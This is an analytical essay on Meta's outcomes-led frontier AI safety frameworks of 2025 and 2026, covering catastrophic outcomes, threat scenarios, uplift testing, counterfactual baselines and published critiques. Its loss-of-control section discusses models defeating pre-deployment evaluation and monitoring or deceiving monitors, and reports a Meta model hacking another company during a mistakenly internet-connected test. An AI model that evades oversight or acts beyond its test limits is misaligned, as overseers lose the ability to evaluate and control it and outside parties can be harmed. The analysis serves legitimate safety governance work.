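# Meta's outcomes-led approach to setting frontier AI risk thresholds

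## How Meta turns a catastrophic outcome into a risk threshold

In February 2025 Meta, which develops the Llama AI models, published its rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Under the method, which Meta calls "outcomes-led", the company first names the catastrophes it wants to prevent, then rates a model by how much it would help someone cause one, rather than by its abilities alone. Starting from catastrophes gives the rules a fairly stable basis, but the rating depends on a judgement of how much the particular model would help, and in 2025 Meta had no fixed number for that.

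These rules come from Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 3 February 2025 (the 2025 framework), which Meta replaced on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (the 2026 framework). The 2026 framework keeps the outcomes-led method but changes the test of how much a model must contribute to a harm, and how Meta responds when a model meets that test.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

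A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states in advance how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Thresholds tie a test result to an action. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a threshold as a predefined notion of risk that marks when a developer must do more to avoid an unacceptable outcome. The Forum gives two reasons for setting thresholds in advance. Without them, decisions about safety measures tend to become ad hoc. Defences against biological weapons or serious cyberattacks may also take a long time to prepare,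 so they may not be ready in time if a developer starts only after finding the danger.

Meta wrote its framework to fulfil a voluntary commitment it made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, Meta and fifteen other companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set out thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies also promised to explain how they had chosen those thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. If no mitigation could bring a model's risk below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all.

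The commitments let a company base its risk thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Meta based its thresholds on outcomes and published its framework days before the Paris summit of February 2025.

A promise to hold back a model was a bigger step for Meta than for most developers, because Meta was known for open-weight releases. It published its models' parameters so that anyone could run and alter them, and nobody can undo such a release. Meta still called open-sourcing AI "not optional" in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the post that accompanied the framework. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy found it refreshing that Meta now acknowledged that some models may be too dangerous to release, but added that Meta had already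 committed in Seoul to identifying such limits.

### From an outcome to a test

The chain starts with a catastrophic outcome, which Meta (2025) defines as a large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity that could plausibly result from access to frontier AI. An outcome must also pass four criteria to get onto the list, among them that nobody can already bring it about with existing tools. The 2025 framework has six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons:

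- **Cyber 1:** an automated attack that compromises a corporate-scale network from end to end, even though the network follows best security practice.
- **Cyber 2:** automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical, previously unknown flaws in popular and well-secured software, before defenders can find and patch them.
- **Cyber 3:** widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams, carried out at scale.
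- **CB 1:** the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill.
- **CB 2:** the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled people.
- **CB 3:** the development, by highly skilled people, of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities.

Meta stressed that the list did not reflect what its models could do at the time.

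Meta works backwards from each outcome through threat modelling, which is central to its method. Its staff, with outside experts where needed, map the causal pathways by which different attackers, including states, could use a model to cause the outcome. They then write threat scenarios, each describing a course of events that could be enough to produce it. The outcome CB 1 has two scenarios. In one, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill acquires the scientific and operational ability for complex chemical and biological work. In the other, such a cell can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. For each scenario, the modellers list the enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a model would need to make the scenario possible. Meta publishes only examples of these capabilities because it has not settled how to balance openness against security.

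A threat scenario need not cover the whole pathway to a catastrophe. Meta describes each scenario as an essential part of the pathway, and infers that if a model cannot uniquely enable that part, a barrier remains and nobody can use the model to reach the outcome. This inference holds only if every pathway to the outcome includes a scenario on Meta's list. Meta is not quite consistent, because it also calls the scenarios "potentially sufficient" to produce the outcome, and a scenario can be sufficient without being essential. In its 2026 framework, Meta dropped the claim that each scenario is an essential part. It now aims for scenarios that represent the pathway from end to end, and concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated all of them.

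Testing starts on an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training. Meta calls this round an "absence validation test". Evaluators check whether the model has all of a scenario's enabling capabilities to a sufficient degree. If it does not, training continues, and the evaluators keep comparing the model with a reference class, a group of similar models from Meta and other developers. Meta has no fixed set of tests for every model. If a model is good at coding, for instance, Meta would typically test it for cybersecurity risks.

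If all the enabling capabilities are present, the evaluators assess whether someone could carry out the scenario with the model. They may use red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get harmful help from the model, or an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it with only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and older AI models. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups. Evaluators also try to give the model the tools and supporting software that a particular attacker might add. They may also consider obstacles outside the model, such as the need for money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratory access.

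The order saves effort because the simpler tests filter out most models before anyone organises a human study. It also relies heavily on the list of enabling capabilities. A model could pass the absence test and still provide what an attacker lacked, if he could supply the model's missing ability himself or get it from another system. Meta's allowance for outside tools covers some of this, and the 2026 framework adds that Meta may also consider risks from several models in combination.

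### The three levels

The evaluators' findings lead to one of three levels, which Meta calls risk thresholds. The term usually has a stricter meaning. The Frontier Model Forum uses it for an explicit limit on estimated risk, typically the probability of a given size of harm, as when aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Meta's levels don't include probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes Meta from the other developers it compares because Meta uses this term.

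In the 2025 framework Meta set the levels and its responses as follows:

| Level | What puts a model there | Response | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to execute one | Do not release | A core research team |
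| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release | Depends on the release strategy |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Meta largely dropped this demanding test in 2026. Moderate is the lowest level on the scale, so it also includes models with no dangerous abilities.

When Meta assigns the levels, it takes into account mitigations, which are measures that lower a model's risk, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering for misuse, or releasing it in stages so that others can prepare. If a model is rated high risk, Meta works to reduce the risk to moderate. A leadership team then reviews the remaining risk and can approve the release, ask for more testing, or require further mitigations. For models below the critical level, Meta also weighs the benefits when deciding how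 to develop and release them.

Meta's "stop development" measure can be temporary. When a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and investigates whether any other barrier remains between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds the barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario and repeats the assessment, which can lower the model's risk rating to high. Development stays halted only if Meta finds neither another barrier nor an adequate mitigation. There is a case for this process, since a catastrophe is further off when a barrier remains. But it lets Meta change the threshold after a model has crossed it, when the company has the most to gain from a lower rating.

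Meta's 2026 framework keeps the names of the 2025 risk levels but changes the responses to them. Meta may now continue developing a model rated critical, or deploy one rated high, once it has shown that its safeguards are sufficient. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a model for AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model would reach the high level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower with them.

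### Cyber 2 from outcome to level

Cyber 2 concerns "zero-days", software flaws that the makers don't yet know about and so haven't patched. The outcome in the 2025 framework is that attackers automatically find and exploit critical zero-days in popular software that follows good security practice, faster than defenders can respond. In Meta's one threat scenario for this outcome, an automated system finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. It does so quickly, for far less than such services cost on the black market, or both. Meta's example of an enabling capability is reliably finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in complex, real-world code.

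Suppose a new Meta model has learned to code well. Meta would then run cybersecurity tests, for which it has developed and published a suite called CyberSecEval. If the model can solve small exercises but fails on real code, it lacks the enabling capability, and its risk for this outcome is moderate.

Suppose a later checkpoint does find serious flaws in real code. The evaluators then have to determine how much this helps an attacker. If skilled people work much faster with the model but still can't complete the scenario on the terms Meta describes, the uplift is significant and the risk level is high, so Meta keeps the model in-house until mitigations lower the risk. If the model does a month of expert work by itself, quickly and cheaply, and nobody could have managed that without it, then it uniquely enables the scenario, and Meta has to assess whether it can mitigate the risk.

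The same model could be critical if Meta publishes its weights but below critical if Meta keeps it closed. When Meta runs the model on its own servers, it can filter requests and block suspicious accounts. It can't do this when people run the published weights themselves, and they can also train away the model's refusals.

If mitigation fails, Meta looks for further barriers to the outcome. In Cyber 2, one could be patching, because the outcome requires attackers to move faster than defenders, while the scenario mentions only difficulty, cost and time. Meta might conclude that software makers with good tools of their own could patch fast enough, add a scenario about patching to the framework and lower the model's risk level to high. The strength of Meta's evidence that defenders were that fast would determine whether the change was justified or merely convenient.

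The month of expert work is the only figure in the scenario. Meta puts no number on "significantly less" cost, on a "short amount of time" or on the reliability that the enabling capability requires.

### Judgement in place of numbers

Meta admits in a footnote to its 2025 framework that "the science of evaluation is not sufficiently robust" to supply definitive metrics for uplift. In another footnote, it writes that current evaluations do not allow a fixed set of metrics for judging whether a model performs well enough across enabling capabilities. Experts therefore deliberate over the evidence, with third parties where Meta thinks it appropriate, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift.

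The lack of a number for "sufficient performance" and "significant uplift" is awkward because Meta uses both terms to make decisions. A model goes on to the deeper tests only if it shows "sufficient performance". "Significant uplift" separates high risk from moderate risk, and so the models Meta withholds from those it releases.

Four days after Meta's framework appeared, the Frontier Model Forum also wrote that reliable risk estimates for frontier AI are hard to produce, because historical data is lacking and the systems may fail in unprecedented ways. A made-up number would have been worse than an honest judgement. Still, the Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Meta's senior staff could make that assessment themselves, but an outsider with the same test results could not check it, because the 2025 framework does not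 give the scores that would count or a rule for combining them.

By April 2026 Meta had filled part of the gap. Its testing for Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 now begins with simple hacking exercises, and the model gets ten attempts at each. A model that stays below a 75% success rate in every category is rated moderate or lower. One that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta will not deploy it in the planned form until evaluators have run harder and more realistic challenges. For Cyber 2, a working demonstration that an agent built on the model can exploit a critical flaw in a popular, real code base would, for example, confirm the high rating.

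The 75% figure measures what a model can do in an exercise. Meta still sets no figure for uplift, the improvement in an attacker's chances. For chemical and biological weapons, the new figures concern safeguards. For example, Meta requires refusals or safe answers to at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons development, and to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round the safeguards. Whether a model is capable enough to be rated high in that domain still depends on a comparison with human experts and the judgement of the people making that comparison.

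## Meta's reasons for starting from outcomes, and the objections

Starting from outcomes is harder than only testing a model for dangerous abilities, because Meta must also judge what people could do with those abilities. In the 2025 framework, Meta gives four reasons for taking this approach anyway. The reasons are fairly convincing for attacks that people carry out with a model's help, but less so for dangers that build slowly or come from the model's own behaviour. In 2026, Meta had to adjust its method to cover some of those dangers.

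### The case for outcomes

Meta begins by observing that people can use the same AI capability for good and for ill in many fields. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the attacker who wants to exploit them and the maker who wants to patch them, so Meta cannot judge how dangerous the model is from its skill alone. This is hard to dispute, but whether the good and bad uses cancel out depends on who gets the model first and how fast each side can act. In the 2026 framework, Meta promises to study this balance when a model's cyber skills reach the level that calls for safeguards, and to consider giving defenders special access.

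Meta also expects a list of dangerous outcomes to stay current longer than a list of dangerous capabilities. Models keep gaining new abilities, so a list of capabilities would need constant revision, but a large biological attack will be just as harmful in ten years. Meta therefore hoped for thresholds that were "precise and somewhat durable". These two aims are in tension. "Prevent a biological catastrophe" would never go out of date, but it would give an evaluator almost no guidance. A more precise outcome specifies a target, an attacker or a cost, any of which can go out of date.

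Starting from outcomes is also meant to help Meta set priorities. Meta wanted to concentrate on the catastrophes it considered most urgent, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never plausibly pose. Every developer has to set priorities because expert time is limited. But deciding which outcomes are urgent and which are theoretical still takes judgment, and Meta published no estimates to support its choice. It also noted in the same document that experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop and when.

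Finally, Meta argues that a developer who judges by capability alone will see risk where there is none and hold back useful models. A model might know as much biology as someone with a doctorate and still not enable an attacker to make a weapon, because the attacker lacks materials, a laboratory or practical skill. Nuclear weapons are probably the best example, since Meta explains in its 2026 framework that the main obstacle to making them is access to materials, rather than expert information that a model could provide. A developer who withheld a model because it knew a lot of nuclear physics might deprive researchers of a tool without making anyone much safer.

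### Why this suited an open-weight developer

Meta couldn't filter or monitor the use of published weights, so its main option when it found a worrying capability was to withhold the model. An over-cautious threshold would therefore have blocked entire releases. In the post that accompanied the 2025 framework, Meta argued that free access to powerful technology lets more people compete and innovate, and that America's economic strength and national security depend on it. On that view, each model withheld unnecessarily would have reduced those benefits.

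The same facts are a reason for more caution, since Meta can't take back a model it has underestimated. A barrier that protects people today may disappear while the model is still in circulation, for instance if a later tool supplies the laboratory skill that attackers lacked. Before a release, Meta would need to consider which barriers will still exist in several years. Its 2025 promise to test models with the tools available in "the current ecosystem" is a weaker safeguard.

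Meta also argued that openness improves risk assessment because outside researchers can examine the models. They may well find things that Meta's staff missed, but they would mostly find them after the release, in time to help with the next model.

Meta has since dropped much of this language. In the 2025 framework, Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly. The 2026 framework leaves out that sentence, and in it Meta explains its method without the warning about over-ascribing risk or the phrase "theoretical risks". These changes are consistent, since a company less committed to open release loses less by being cautious, but Meta doesn't connect them.

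### Have the outcomes lasted?

Meta's revision of April 2026, fourteen months after the first version, allows an early test of the claim that outcomes last.

| Outcome | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Automated compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice | An easier or cheaper cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss; the target has security typical of its kind |
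| Cyber 2 | Automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from large-scale fraud, extortion and scams |
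| CB 1 | Known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons spread to people of low or moderate skill | Essentially the same |
| CB 2 | High-impact biological weapons spread to highly skilled people | High-impact biological or chemical weapons spread to highly skilled people |
| CB 3 | Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | The same |
| Loss of control | None | Two outcomes: people can no longer evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment, or can no longer monitor its behaviour in operation |

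All six original outcomes remain in some form, and two hardly changed, but Cyber 1 changed substantially. It now covers victims with typical protection, whereas in 2025 the victim had to have the best available protection. A model that could cripple ordinary hospitals but not a well-defended bank would now meet the description if the harm were large enough, which it would not have done under the 2025 wording. Meta also removed the requirement to outpace defenders from Cyber 2, which eliminates the most obvious argument that fast patching keeps the outcome out of reach.

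Chemical weapons were already a known danger in 2025, so the 2026 addition to CB 2 probably corrects an omission from Meta's first list.

Two of Meta's 2025 cyber outcomes described an attacker's abilities rather than the harm caused. How much harm a break-in to a company's network causes depends on what the attacker does next. Meta later added casualties and financial loss, so all three cyber outcomes now refer to actual damage, although it puts no figure on "large-scale" or "significant".

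Still, Meta claimed only that outcomes outlast capabilities, and the revision supports that claim. Meta reworded the Cyber 1 outcome but replaced the capabilities it listed as enabling it. In 2025 it gave one example, the ability to solve complex hacking exercises like a professional. By 2026 it had replaced this with four others, including running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms and writing personalised phishing messages on a massive scale. However, one revision in fourteen months is weak evidence, and Meta also added a new domain in that time.

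The changes are also hard for outsiders to follow. Meta promises to justify each modification in its change log. The log lists the addition of loss of control, but not the new security standard in Cyber 1 or the chemical weapons in CB 2.

### The four criteria for a catastrophe

Meta set its four criteria for listing an outcome in 2025 and kept them, with a changed baseline for "net new", in 2026:

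- *Plausible*: Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one threat scenario along it that evaluators can simulate.
- *Catastrophic*: the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- *Net new*: nobody can yet bring about the outcome as described, for instance at that scale or at that cost, with existing tools and resources.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: once the outcome occurs, people feel its catastrophic effects immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent them.

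Meta chose these criteria so that it could run the tests and base its decisions on evidence. They suit a biological attack, which has an attacker, a sequence of steps and a clear moment of disaster, but are much less suited to other dangers.

A company could gradually lose human oversight of its AI systems by handing them more and more decisions, until its staff forget how to check them and nobody can step in when one goes badly wrong. This would be net new, and it would be catastrophic if the systems controlled something important enough. But evaluators would struggle to simulate it, because the danger comes from years of change in an organisation or a whole society, which a test of one model can't reproduce.

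The loss of oversight counts as irremediable, almost by definition, if Meta describes it as the point after which nobody can regain oversight. But the time to act is before that point, during the slow erosion, when the problem still fails the criterion because managers could retrain their staff and take decisions back. Meta acknowledges in the 2026 framework that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or allow a partial remedy, and leaves those to safety processes outside the framework.

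Automated AI research poses a different problem because it harms nobody directly, though it might speed up the development of more dangerous models. In its 2025 framework, Meta treated it only as an enabling capability that might enhance a model's other abilities and that evaluators should allow for. A model could therefore have become an excellent AI researcher without triggering any threshold, as long as it brought none of the six outcomes closer. In 2026 Meta included automated research in a threat scenario in which AI development accelerates until new capabilities emerge faster than an organisation can evaluate them.

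### What the list leaves out

Meta's plausibility criterion lets it set aside a danger as theoretical if it is too remote for anyone to simulate, and its novelty criterion excludes harms that attackers can already cause. A developer looking for reasons to release a model could use these criteria to argue that many dangers don't count. Meta does need some filter, or it would have to investigate every disaster that anyone could imagine. But excluding "theoretical risks" is more worrying than excluding existing harms, because a risk can be real, and may be large, before anyone knows how to test for it.

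The Center for AI Policy made a more specific complaint in February 2025: Meta covered only misuse. It found this strange when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend of the year. An agent can take actions that its user never asked for, so it might cause harm without an attacker. The complaint was fair, because threat modelling in the 2025 framework began with an attacker and so left out scenarios without one. Meta mentioned deception by a model only as a possible cause of unreliable test results.

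In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer raised a broader objection to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They published it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but wrote in their own names. They argue that all five companies list the risks they have identified without estimating the total risk, which includes dangers nobody has thought of. They compare the problem to crossing a minefield, where you need a plan for the mines you can't detect as well as for those you can.

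Collman and colleagues criticize Meta's plausibility criterion. They argue that a causal pathway to some harm may exist even if Meta fails to find one. They grant that an unsuccessful search is some evidence of safety, but object that Meta then leaves the harm out altogether. They do credit Meta with stating the conditions under which it would halt development.

Collman and colleagues want a numerical estimate, even a rough one, of the risk from pathways that nobody anticipated, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe. They reason that a 20% chance and a 0.2% chance call for very different decisions, so a guess to the nearest order of magnitude is better than none. Their criticism is more convincing than their proposed solution, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes against which to check such a guess, and two honest teams might differ by a factor of a hundred. Giving a number would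 at least require Meta to state how much room it leaves for its own mistakes, which it doesn't do now. But the same criticism applies to the other four companies, so it gives no reason to prefer their methods to Meta's.

Meta replies that the list of outcomes can grow. In the 2025 framework, Meta planned periodic workshops with experts to look for new outcomes, possibly in new domains, although it reserved the right to remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. In the 2026 framework, Meta promises a review at least once a year, says it will learn from serious incidents and near misses, and acknowledges that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

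The list grew, and the new domain covers much of what the Center for AI Policy found missing. But adding to the list helps only once somebody has noticed a danger, and for an open-weight model that may be after the release. In 2026 Meta allowed for some uncertainty by writing that a model can reach the critical level partly because of novel catastrophic risks that Meta can't adequately characterise or limit. As written, however, this applies to a model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario, so Meta could still miss a danger outside every scenario on the list.

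### Loss of control

Meta uses "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and can't feasibly regain it. Both of Meta's outcomes are failures of control mechanisms, the technical and organisational measures that keep people in charge, rather than the disasters that could follow. The two outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor a system while it runs.

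Meta says it can't reasonably foresee many of the final harms or when they would happen. But it found that many pathways to those harms involve failures of the same few control mechanisms. Those mechanisms exist today, so evaluators can check whether a model could defeat them. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a model did, because it doesn't think a system outside human control can realistically be expected to always perform as intended.

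This does concede a limit of the method. In 2025 Meta worked backwards from a catastrophe, which it can't do when it can't name one. The new outcomes also fit Meta's criteria poorly. Losing the ability to test a model isn't devastating in itself, and if the cause were simply that development had moved too fast, Meta could slow down until its evaluators caught up. The outcomes meet the criteria only if the assumption about what comes later holds.

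The concession was sensible, though. Staff at a nuclear plant keep their instruments working without first listing every accident that a failure could cause. Meta also keeps most of its original procedure, substituting a failure of control for the final catastrophe.

The drawback is that Meta again infers danger largely from what a model can do, which it warned against in 2025. Meta partly makes up for this by also testing propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave. A model that could deceive its monitors won't necessarily do so. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's post announcing the new framework, reported that its Muse Spark model lacked the autonomous capability needed to pose loss-of-control risks.

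Gradual loss of oversight and failure to contain an AI system are still not on the main list. Meta classes them as "emerging" outcomes, which may be catastrophic but which it can't yet evaluate well enough to include, so it has set no thresholds for them. In August 2026, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, after an outside testing firm, Irregular, mistakenly gave it internet access (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular denied that this was a "sandbox escape", a breakout from a sealed test environment (The Straits Times, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*), so the containment failure seems to have begun with a human error.

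## How much a model must contribute to count as dangerous

Besides listing outcomes, Meta has to decide how much a model must help an attacker before it counts as dangerous. The model is rarely the only cause, because an attacker also has textbooks, colleagues, equipment and other AI models. In the 2025 framework, Meta rated a model critical only if the attack would not happen without it. In 2026 it lowered the threshold to a material contribution, but also softened its responses. The lower threshold is an improvement, but Meta has only partly settled what it compares a model with, and the same model can look harmless or alarming depending on the comparison.

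### The 2025 test

In 2025 Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". A model met the critical threshold if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Meta's test is counterfactual. An evaluator compares the world with the model to an otherwise identical world without it. The model uniquely enables a scenario if attackers could carry it out with the model but not without it. Saving them time and trouble is not enough if they could have succeeded anyway. Lawyers call this "but-for" causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's act.

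The test sensibly clears a model that only repeats what is in the library, but it fails when any one of several sources of help would be enough for an attack. Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a small group through building a weapon. If either model were unavailable, the group could use the other, so neither uniquely enables the attack. The Center for AI Policy raised this problem three days after Meta published the framework. It asked whether a model would still count as unique if another model could do the same, or if a small group of human experts could also design the weapon. Meta's definition doesn't settle either question. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also found it unclear how Meta applied the test.

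Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in the law. A worker spends his career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other mines would have given him cancer anyway. Some courts drop the but-for test when several parties contribute to one harm, and hold every company liable.

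The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta would treat a model as a serious threat only if it had all of a scenario's enabling capabilities. This requirement conflicts with the counterfactual test. If an attacker can do everything except one step, and only Meta's model can supply that step, the model meets Meta's definition of uniquely enabling because the attack would not occur without it. Yet Meta could clear the model in its first round of tests because it lacks the other capabilities.

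### What Meta compares the model with

Below the critical level, Meta used uplift to separate high risk from moderate, and that rating also depends on what the new model is compared with. The control group in Meta's uplift studies may use "existing AI models". If one of those is already as dangerous as the new model, the study will find little uplift, and Meta could rate the new model moderate and release it.

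*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to whichever baseline is used, but only the post-AI baseline rises with each release.

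In a hypothetical example, a group trying to build a weapon has a 2% chance of success without AI. Developers then release six models in turn, each of which raises the chance by 3 percentage points. Together, the six models raise it by 18 points, to 20%.

| Model | Chance of success | Gain over the previous model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 8% | 3 points | 6 points |
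| Third | 11% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 14% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 17% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Sixth | 20% | 3 points | 18 points |

If the developers consider an increase of 5 points significant, none of the six models reaches that threshold when they compare it with the previous model, but the second model already does when they compare it with a baseline without AI. If a hundred such groups tried, about two would succeed at the start and about twenty at the end.

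An uplift study would probably miss the individual steps as well, so a developer could run an honest study of every model and detect no increase each time. Researchers would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 50 in each group for a rise from 2% to 20%.

Measuring each model's contribution as a relative increase would make matters worse. In the example, the first model raises the chance of success by 150% and the sixth by only about 18%, though each adds the same number of successful attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. It also points out that the right baseline is unclear for many AI risks. For example, it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include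 a developer's own models or only those of competitors.

That uncertainty alone makes a threshold hard to apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on a model's rating. Two evaluators with identical results for the sixth model could still rate it differently if one compared it with the fifth and the other with no AI.

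*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected across the industry. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that developers who compare new models with earlier AI may come to treat growing potential for harm as acceptable progress. Neither paper measures how often this has happened, but small increases in risk can add up even when developers act in good faith.

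### When withholding a model adds little safety

A serious argument for the post-AI baseline is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model deprives legitimate users of it and protects almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also favors marginal over total risk for dangers that AI makes worse rather than creates, such as cyberattacks.

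*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it cautions that comparing the model with existing capabilities on release day isn't enough to determine how much harm can follow, because users can train the model further and weaken its protections.

For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold before a developer can match a rival's weaker safeguards without adding to the total risk:

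- Attackers know about the rival's dangerous model. They may instead use a more famous one, and fail if its safeguards hold.
- They can switch to the rival's model easily. Running an open-weight model takes hardware and skill that some attackers don't have.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because different models have different strengths.

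An open-weight developer also needs to check that the existing help is just as permanent and unsupervised. A rival that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. If Meta published the weights of an equally capable model, nobody could restrict access to those abilities any more. A closed model is therefore a poor baseline for an open release, even when the two have identical abilities.

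The argument works best when an equally capable open-weight model is already widely available and attackers know how to use it, because blocking a second one would do little to prevent misuse. The argument is weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of people using unsafe models. It is also weaker for loss of control. Williams and colleagues note that two models that each carry a 1% chance of it could double the probability.

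Even where the argument holds, it is only about whether withholding this model would help. The total risk may still be unacceptable. In the example, a developer might reasonably decide that holding back the sixth model would achieve little, but a 20% chance of success should still alarm the developer and probably a government. A developer therefore needs both baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

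### A gap in the 2025 levels

Read literally, the top two levels of the 2025 framework, critical and high, both exclude a model that enables a threat scenario if another model could also enable it. The model isn't critical, because the scenario would occur without it. It isn't high either, because that level is for a model that gives significant uplift "but does not enable execution of any threat scenario". The remaining level is moderate, which covers models that Meta may release. If the control group can use the other model, the measured uplift may be small enough for a moderate rating. If the control group can't use it, the uplift is significant and none of the three levels fits.

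Meta probably didn't intend this gap in the wording. A charitable reader would take "enable" in the definition of high to mean "uniquely enable", so that high covers any model that gives significant uplift without being indispensable. Elsewhere in the document, Meta describes high and moderate purely by the amount of uplift, which supports this reading. It closes the gap, but the model could still be rated moderate if evaluators measure its uplift against an equally dangerous rival.

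Meta could also avoid the critical level, and the halt to development that came with it, by changing its release plans. The level applied only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta chooses that context. If an open release were too dangerous, Meta could instead propose a heavily filtered service for a few customers, and the model might no longer be critical. A narrower release is safer for the public, but it doesn't make further training safer, because someone could still steal the weights and the next version would probably be more capable.

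### The search for remaining barriers

In 2025, Meta could also respond to a critical rating by looking for a remaining barrier to the catastrophe, adding that barrier as a new threat scenario and reassessing the model. Its rating might then drop to high.

This barrier rule doesn't quite fit Meta's own definitions. A model counts as critical if it uniquely enables even one scenario, and adding a second scenario doesn't change whether it enables the first. To lower the rating, Meta has to treat the two as successive steps and ask whether the model enables both, which makes it much harder for a model to be rated critical. Meta describes the pathways as "often extremely complex", so a team that wanted to find another barrier would usually have more steps to examine.

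A barrier may also disappear while a published model is still in circulation. But the barrier rule mainly let Meta continue development. It would not alone have let Meta publish a model it had downgraded to high risk, because Meta had also promised not to release high-risk models until it had reduced the risk to moderate. A separate provision created more danger of premature release by letting evaluators count practical obstacles, such as cost and laboratory access, when they assessed a model. If those obstacles brought the rating down to moderate, Meta could publish the weights even if the obstacles were unlikely to last.

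Meta dropped the barrier rule in April 2026 but didn't record this in the change log. Evaluators may still consider the practical obstacles.

### What Meta changed in April 2026

The main changes to the tests and responses are as follows:

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | The scenario would not occur without this model | The model is a material factor in the outcome | Tighter |
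| Timing of the rating | Takes mitigations into account | Before mitigations, with a second assessment afterwards | Tighter |
| Baseline for "net new" outcomes | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI | Tighter |
| Control group in uplift studies | May use existing AI models | May use existing AI models | None |
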